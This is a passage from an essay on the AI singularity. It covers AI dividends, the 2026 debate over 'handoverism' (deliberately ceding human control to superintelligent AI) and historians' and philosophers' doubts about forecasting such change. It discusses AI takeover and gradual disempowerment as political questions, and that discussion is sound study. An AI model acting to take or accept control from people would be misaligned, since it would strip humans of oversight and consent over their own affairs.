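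Law and ownership can also protect people who are not economically useful. Retired people do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Since 1982 Alaska has paid every long-term resident an equal yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut that year's payment by about half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the dividend depended on the legislature's annual budget. Alaskans, who can still vote, have fought over the amount ever since. An AI dividend like the one in *AI 2040* would probably need stronger legal protection, especially if the recipients had no other income.

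Abundance could also make it easier to support everyone. In the simplest model of full automation, output per worker grew about 160-fold in fifty years, and by then paying everyone the old average income would take less than 1 per cent of output. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that richer countries tend to be more democratic, and cite the political scientist Carles Boix, who called this "the strongest empirical generalization we have in comparative politics to date". But most rich countries became rich through their people's work, and full automation would change that. A government that can afford public services may still not provide them, as with clinics in Equatorial Guinea.

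### Whether to hand control to a benevolent AI

Some people who expect superintelligence want to give it power deliberately, a position that critics call handoverism. Scott Alexander defended it in October 2026 in *Against Against Handover*, starting from much the same premise as Drago and Laine. He argues that would-be tyrants fail today because workers and soldiers would turn against them. After automation, someone has to command the robot army. A president who commands it can stage a coup, and if three officials must agree, they can divide the country among themselves. He would therefore make the machines loyal to democracy itself. He calls this a form of handover, but notes that countries already trust human soldiers in the same way.

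Human armies, however, contain thousands of people with different consciences, and a plotter has to win over many of them. A million copies of one AI model would probably all make the same mistake. Alexander concedes that the arrangement would be "more final" than the present one. He also proposes a constitutional amendment that would let an AI run for president, and AI representatives that learn each voter's views and negotiate on the voter's behalf. Kulveit's group fears that people will lose their influence. These representatives could give them influence that did not depend on their work, but whoever trained and ran the representatives would have enormous power.

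The writer Ruxandra Teslo attacked the idea of permanent rule by AI in November. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recalls someone who builds AI at a big laboratory telling her that such rule was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option and it was better than everyone dying. She doubts that people could ever establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. She also asks what democracy would mean under such a ruler, when most of humanity would get to consent, and how people would remain useful to one another. The question of consent would remain even if the AI were wise and kind. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, argues that advocates have hardly considered how the transition would go when most people do not want it.

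The argument reached company leaders on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that executives at other companies were criticising a view common inside Anthropic, that people should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He argued that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, even if an AI would decide faster or better. He also distinguished an AI that governs from one that drives a car or designs a drug. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had also rejected a handover that month.

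Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says that other Anthropic leaders have supported AI handover much more openly than Amodei. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community favours it, though this is an impression, not a survey result. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, found Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements.

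In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz argues that the proposed alternatives to handing control to AI are either worse or would soon fall apart, and that the only better plan he knows is not to build superintelligence. Keeping people formally in charge may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues describe parliaments that still vote, but on laws that machines have drafted and only machines can explain. To be able to say no, a parliament would need human staff who could write a law themselves and officers who could refuse an order. Both would cost money every year and would seem unnecessary until they were needed.

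## Whether historians think a singularity can be forecast at all

Forecasters of the singularity rely heavily on history. Roodman fitted a curve to twelve thousand years of it, Hanson identified distinct growth modes in it, and Drago and Laine based their forecast on the record of oil states. Very few of these forecasters are historians. Ian Morris is the best-known exception, and most of his colleagues think he should not have extended his work into the future.

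### Why most historians leave the future alone

Morris told 80,000 Hours that the kindest response from other historians to the projection at the end of *Why the West Rules—For Now* was that it is nice to interest a wider public in history, but that this sort of work is not really serious. He said that a historian who draws lessons about the future tends to end up on the margins of the discipline.

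Earlier writers did not share this reluctance. Thucydides wrote his account of the war between Athens and Sparta for readers who wanted to understand similar events in the future. In the eighteenth century Voltaire, Montesquieu and Adam Smith proposed grand schemes of how societies develop. Morris dates the change to the nineteenth century, when European universities turned history into a profession. Professional historians read original documents in government archives and wrote only what these supported. They looked down on the makers of grand schemes as amateurs, and Morris thinks historians have kept that attitude ever since.

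Historians have also given bad advice. Morris gave the example of an expert who tells a president all about the culture of Iraq and then recommends invading it. He added that his colleagues' scepticism about such advisers tends to disappear when they like the advisers' politics.

Other experts have not done much better. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they did little better than chance when they looked several years ahead. Specialists hardly beat well-read outsiders, and people who explained everything by one big idea did worst. That last finding is worrying for singularity forecasts, which rest on one big idea.

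Historians also object on principle, since nobody has evidence about events that have not happened. Morris accepts this but says historians should work out how to test projections and weigh them against one another, as economists and meteorologists do. However, a meteorologist can check a forecast the next day and repeat the exercise thousands of times, while Morris's own projection is for 2103.

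He also argued that people who imagine the future without studying long trends just copy the present. As a boy in the late 1960s, he noticed that the starship crew in *Star Trek* resembled the staff of a Los Angeles television studio, with a middle-aged white man in charge and a black woman answering the phones.

Morris illustrated the danger with a story about a turkey, similar to the one Bertrand Russell told about a chicken in 1912. Every morning the turkey goes out fearing that something terrible will happen, and every day it eats its corn in peace. After more than 300 such days it decides that the farmyard is safe, but that day is Thanksgiving, and the farmer cuts off its head. Morris thinks people who expect the world to carry on much as it is are making the same mistake. He would start from trends over thousands of years, and ask what drives them and what has broken them in the past.

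The turkey story is an awkward defence of projection, because the turkey had an unbroken trend of more than 300 days. With records of what happened to earlier flocks in ten previous Novembers, it could have forecast Thanksgiving quite well. People have no such records for a singularity, since nobody knows of another species that built minds greater than its own. Morris partly concedes this. He said that people would have to understand things nobody has ever seen to foresee what is coming, which he thinks is impossible, and that long trends are the closest substitute.

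### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that the course of history is unpredictable. He published *The Poverty of Historicism* as a series of articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. By "historicism" he meant the belief that history has rhythms, patterns or laws, and that anyone who discovers them can predict its course. He was thinking mainly of Marx, but also of Plato, Hegel and Oswald Spengler, whose *The Decline of the West* predicted the death of Western civilisation.

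McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's “Historicism”*, takes the argument from the book's preface:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore a theoretical history, comparable to theoretical physics, is impossible.
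5. Historicism needs such a theory, so it collapses.

McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from the farming of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about raising crops, managing land and limiting births.

Popper regarded the claim that future knowledge cannot be predicted as the decisive step in his argument. If someone could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow, the discovery would already have happened. He found this convincing in itself, but he also worked out a formal proof that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because the prediction would come no earlier than the result.

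The proof covers machines, so it would also cover a superintelligence. Such a system might foresee much that people cannot, but it could not foresee its own discoveries, so even a society governed by machines would have an open future.

The argument that history is unpredictable because future knowledge is unpredictable is weaker than it looks. People can sometimes predict how much knowledge will grow, or what it will make possible, without knowing what it will consist of. From the 1990s, for example, chip makers published joint plans for what chips should be able to do up to fifteen years later, including improvements that no engineer yet knew how to make. Some facts about the future also depend little on discoveries. The number of people over forty at the end of 2066 cannot exceed the number alive today, unless software minds count as people.

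### Laws, trends and conditional forecasts

Popper admitted that his argument is compatible with many social predictions. Economists, for instance, can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. McDonough gives the example of a forecast that particular tax cuts, in a particular state of the economy, will produce growth of 2 or 3 per cent over the next year, barring catastrophes.

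The models of full automation take this conditional form. Korinek and Suh forecast what happens to wages if machines become able to do every task, and Hanson describes a society that would follow if cheap copies of human minds came before other AI. Popper's argument does not apply to the reasoning in either case, but it does count against anyone who claims to know that the condition will be met, or that nothing people learn in the meantime will make the forecast wrong.

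Popper was much more critical of forecasts based on trends. He argued that a law of nature holds whenever its conditions are met, while a trend describes one stretch of time and lasts only as long as the circumstances behind it. Population growth, for example, might continue for thousands of years and then change within a decade. Von Foerster's group published the doomsday equation three years after Popper's book came out, and the world population growth rate peaked three years later.

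Kurzweil called his trend the law of accelerating returns, and so made the error Popper described of mistaking a trend for a law. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he treats it as proof that the singularity is inevitable, not just likely.

Popper also pointed out that the history of human society is a single process. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, he observed that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, will not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Biologists can predict it because they have seen many caterpillars. Roodman has only one series and Hanson only two transitions, so they face the same shortage of cases.

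A defender of Marx can reply, as Mises Wire notes, that he described tendencies and never claimed they were certain to prevail. Roodman and Morris could say the same with better reason, because both allow for collapse. But a tendency that may end at any time is poor support for a particular date. Forecasts can also make themselves wrong, as *AI 2027* would if officials acted on it. McDonough argues that Marx, by publishing his account of capitalism's weaknesses, showed capitalists how to prevent the revolution.

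McDonough thinks Popper's argument succeeds against Marx but fails against Spengler, who claimed an intuitive feeling for the life of civilisations and never offered a science. This defence of Spengler has a serious weakness, because a reader who lacks that feeling cannot check his claims.

Vinge tied his limit on prediction to one event, the arrival of minds greater than human ones. Popper's limit applies whenever people are learning, so it existed in 1750 and still does, and it matters more the further ahead a forecaster looks. It also does not depend on the forecaster's intelligence. If Popper is right, even a superhuman mind would be unable to foresee its own affairs, though Vinge's argument allows that it might foresee human affairs very well.

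An intelligence explosion would combine the two limits, because it would both speed up the growth of knowledge and produce superhuman minds. Suppose new discoveries usually make forecasts unreliable after ten years. If a century of discovery arrived in a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, forecasts might become unreliable after one year.

### Simon on change without a precedent

Some theorists of history have asked whether a singularity could belong to history, understood as a story that connects the past with what comes next. They start from the work of Reinhart Koselleck, a German historian who in the 1970s studied the gap between what people have experienced and what they expect.

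Koselleck argued that in a medieval farming village, the distance between experience and expectation was small. People expected their children's lives to resemble their grandparents', and the one great change they did expect, the end of the world, lay outside ordinary time. From about 1750, revolutions and inventions kept producing things nobody had seen, so experience became a poorer guide. People then filled the gap with the idea of progress, in which the future would be different but would continue a single process called history. Before then, writers had mostly spoken of histories in the plural, each of some particular thing. Koselleck called the new usage a "collective singular".

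Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a theorist who has worked at Bielefeld University, thinks the idea of progress can no longer fill the gap. In *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019), he argues that the modern idea of history always had one central subject, such as humanity, reason or freedom, which passed through stages but remained itself. In his view, a singularity would replace that subject with another by creating beings that had never been human and a condition that was no longer human. He finds even the phrase "epochal transformation" misleading, because it sounds like one more stage. His next book, *The Epochal Event* (2020), nevertheless used the word "epochal" for changes that entangle people, technology and nature.

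Simon (2018), in *History Begins in the Future*, sets the two ideas of history side by side.

| | Modern idea, since the Enlightenment | Idea that Simon finds since 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| The future | Fulfils what was already present in the past | Brings a new subject that has no origin in the past |
| Change | One subject develops through stages | A new subject replaces the old one |
| History as a whole | A single development | A series of breaks |

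Simon comes close to Vinge when he remarks that a greater-than-human intelligence would, in principle, remain "inaccessible to the human mind." But he is asking how people's sense of history changes once they find a singularity, nuclear war or climate catastrophe believable. He makes no forecast, and his argument does not depend on whether any of these happens, so his work is not evidence that a singularity will or will not come.

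Simon criticizes historians for usually responding to something new by looking for its ancestors. When scientists proposed the Anthropocene, a geological epoch shaped by human beings, historians debated whether it began 250 years ago with the steam engine or thousands of years ago with farming or hunting. Simon doubts that this debate helps people at a climate conference, because an Anthropocene that began eleven thousand years ago would not seem urgent. He also complains that histories that trace robots back to medieval automata make today's worries look quaint.

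Some historians already work differently. Simon's example is Samuel Moyn's *The Last Utopia* (2010), which argues that human rights in the present sense emerged in the 1970s. Most of the book argues that ideas from Greek philosophy, Christianity and the Enlightenment were not early versions of human rights.

Simon sees a difficulty in his own position, which is that nobody can make sense of something unlike everything they know. He proposes seeing the past as a series of unprecedented changes too, so that at least the experience of being surprised is familiar. This is sensible, but it makes comparison with past transitions possible again. If farming was also an unprecedented change, historians can ask how quickly it came, who gained from it and how much anyone foresaw.

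That is close to what Morris does. He told 80,000 Hours that an Ice Age hunter could have grasped the idea of an economy thirty times as large, but not that it would mean villages, kings and ploughing, and the end of everything the hunter held dear. Simon and Morris disagree about the index. Morris scores foragers, Romans and the society of 2103 on one scale, so he has to assume that one thing has been developing all along.

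Simon's description fits some forecasts better than others. In an excerpt from his book, Simon (2020) contrasts modern utopias, which people would reach gradually, with present-day dystopias, which threaten as a sudden event. Yet *Gradual Disempowerment* describes people losing control without any such event. Kurzweil's singularity continues earlier history. *The singularity of Raymond Kurzweil as a vision of history* explains that he divides the history of the universe into six epochs in which the amount of information keeps increasing, and that the merger of people with their technology is the fifth. This is a clear case of the developmental story that Simon thinks the singularity has broken.

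Apolline Taillandier, who studies political thought, examined such differences in a 2021 article in *History and Theory*. Her title quotes "Staring into the Singularity", the 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky imagined computers doubling their own speed. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind, tell more than one kind of story about the future. In some, free individuals improve themselves step by step, much as liberals have long hoped. In others, a sudden break ends human control, or people must prevent a catastrophe. These stories call for different politics, which readers will miss if they treat "the singularity" as a single vision of the future.

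### The singularity as an end-time story

Some scholars think that singularity forecasters still expect the end of the world, as Koselleck's villagers did. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued this in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt out of place in a corrupt world and believed that God would soon replace it with a perfect one, where the faithful would live for ever in purified bodies. Geraci found the same outline in the work of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, with evolution and computing in place of God, and people escaping death by moving their minds into machines. Geraci, who spent time with roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, also thought that such promises helped the field win prestige and money.

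Singularity forecasts do resemble the Christian hope of salvation, but other modern ideas may resemble it too. The philosopher Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the modern idea of historical progress is a secular version of that hope. If he is right, socialism and the ordinary belief that each generation will live better than the last have the same origin. Simon, who discusses Löwith in a note to his 2018 essay, holds instead that Enlightenment writers invented the modern idea of history and did not inherit it from Christianity.

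Even if Geraci is right about where the idea came from, its origin doesn't settle whether it is true. In 1931 the Belgian priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. In 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation left over from the beginning, and most physicists accepted that the universe had begun at some point.

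The religious reading can still suggest where to look for wishful thinking. For example, forecasters might place the singularity just inside their own lifetimes so that they can hope to be saved. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no sign of this pattern. They did find that over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, which is near enough to be exciting but too far off to be checked soon.

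Geraci's comparison counts most against the promises with the least other support, such as Kurzweil's predictions of endless life and benevolent superhuman minds. The growth curves and milestone charts are at least based on data, even if the data are poor.

### What historians are saying about AI

A few historians have addressed AI directly this year. Adam Tooze, an economic historian at Columbia University, shares some of Simon's impatience with precedents. In *Against historic normalization*, published in October, Tooze (2026) lists the comparisons commentators make, including fascism, the nuclear arms race and the Cold War. He sees the same pattern each time, in which people begin with uncertainty, turn to history and come away with a story that ends tolerably well, though they rarely say so. Fascism lost, the West survived the arms race, and talk of the Manhattan Project, which built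 the first atom bombs, tends to leave out Hiroshima.

Tooze thinks such analogies lead people to underestimate the danger, and above all how new the situation is. In an accompanying article for the *Financial Times*, he argued that the AI race differs from the Manhattan Project because private fortunes, risky bonds and stock prices drive it. He repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the atom bomb would not have caused a stock-market crash. This is also a historical comparison, but Tooze uses it to find differences.

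*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) makes a reassuring comparison between AI and nuclear technology, the industrial revolution and the computer. It emphasises that no past transition was a singularity in the strict sense. People did eventually learn to govern each of these transitions, but none was driven by greater-than-human minds, so the record offers little reassurance about one that would be.

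Some analogies are less reassuring. In an earlier newsletter, *What times are these*, Tooze quotes the historian Niall Ferguson on the question "Are we the horses?", which another historian, Matthew Lowenstein, had asked in 2023. American farms had roughly 20 million horses in the 1910s and 1.6 million in 1974. Ferguson writes that the engine made most horses disappear rather than making them unemployed. He says that language models are rapidly getting better at the things he does well, and finds it quite plausible that he is a mid-twentieth-century horse.

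The comparison leaves out that the horses disappeared because their owners stopped breeding them, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children. One of Tooze's readers added that horses never owned the steam engines, and that workers fought for and eventually won a share of what machines produced. Drago and Laine's discussion of oil states raised the question of whether people could do that again once nobody needed their labour.

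According to Mediafax, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January that political and business leaders judge AI over years or decades, while its real effects will take about 200 years to unfold. The first effects of the industrial revolution also seemed manageable, and the dramatic political and social effects came later. Harari expects AI to take over anything made of words, including law and much of religion. In Judaism, for example, the highest authority lies in interpreting sacred texts, and he asks what happens when a machine is the most competent reader of those texts.

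His advice to look past the first effects fits historians' current view that earlier revolutions were slow. The figure of 200 years is much harder to defend, because it is the kind of forecast Popper thought impossible and would be far too long if AI managed much of its own adoption.

Historians of work have tended to warn against attributing changes in work to technology alone. Louis Hyman argued in 2018, when he published *Temp*, a history of insecure jobs in America, that people usually reorganise work first and machines then speed up the change. In England, merchants had households producing for the market, and some employers had gathered workers under one roof, before much machinery was in use. If the same holds for AI, forecasters should watch how companies divide up jobs as closely as they watch what the newest models can do.

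Some forecasts have also been false alarms. Historians including Angus Burgin have written about the American debate over automation in the 1960s. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They said that computers and self-regulating machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour, and asked for a guaranteed income for everyone. A national commission replied in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Unemployment had by then fallen below 4 per cent, and about twice as many Americans have jobs today as in 1964.

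The commission was right for sixty years because workers who lost their jobs to machines could move to work that machines could not do. Pauling and Myrdal's group had assumed that such work would run out. Historians can explain why it did not run out in the age of the mainframe. How much will be left in the 2030s depends on what AI systems learn to do, which is a question about future knowledge.
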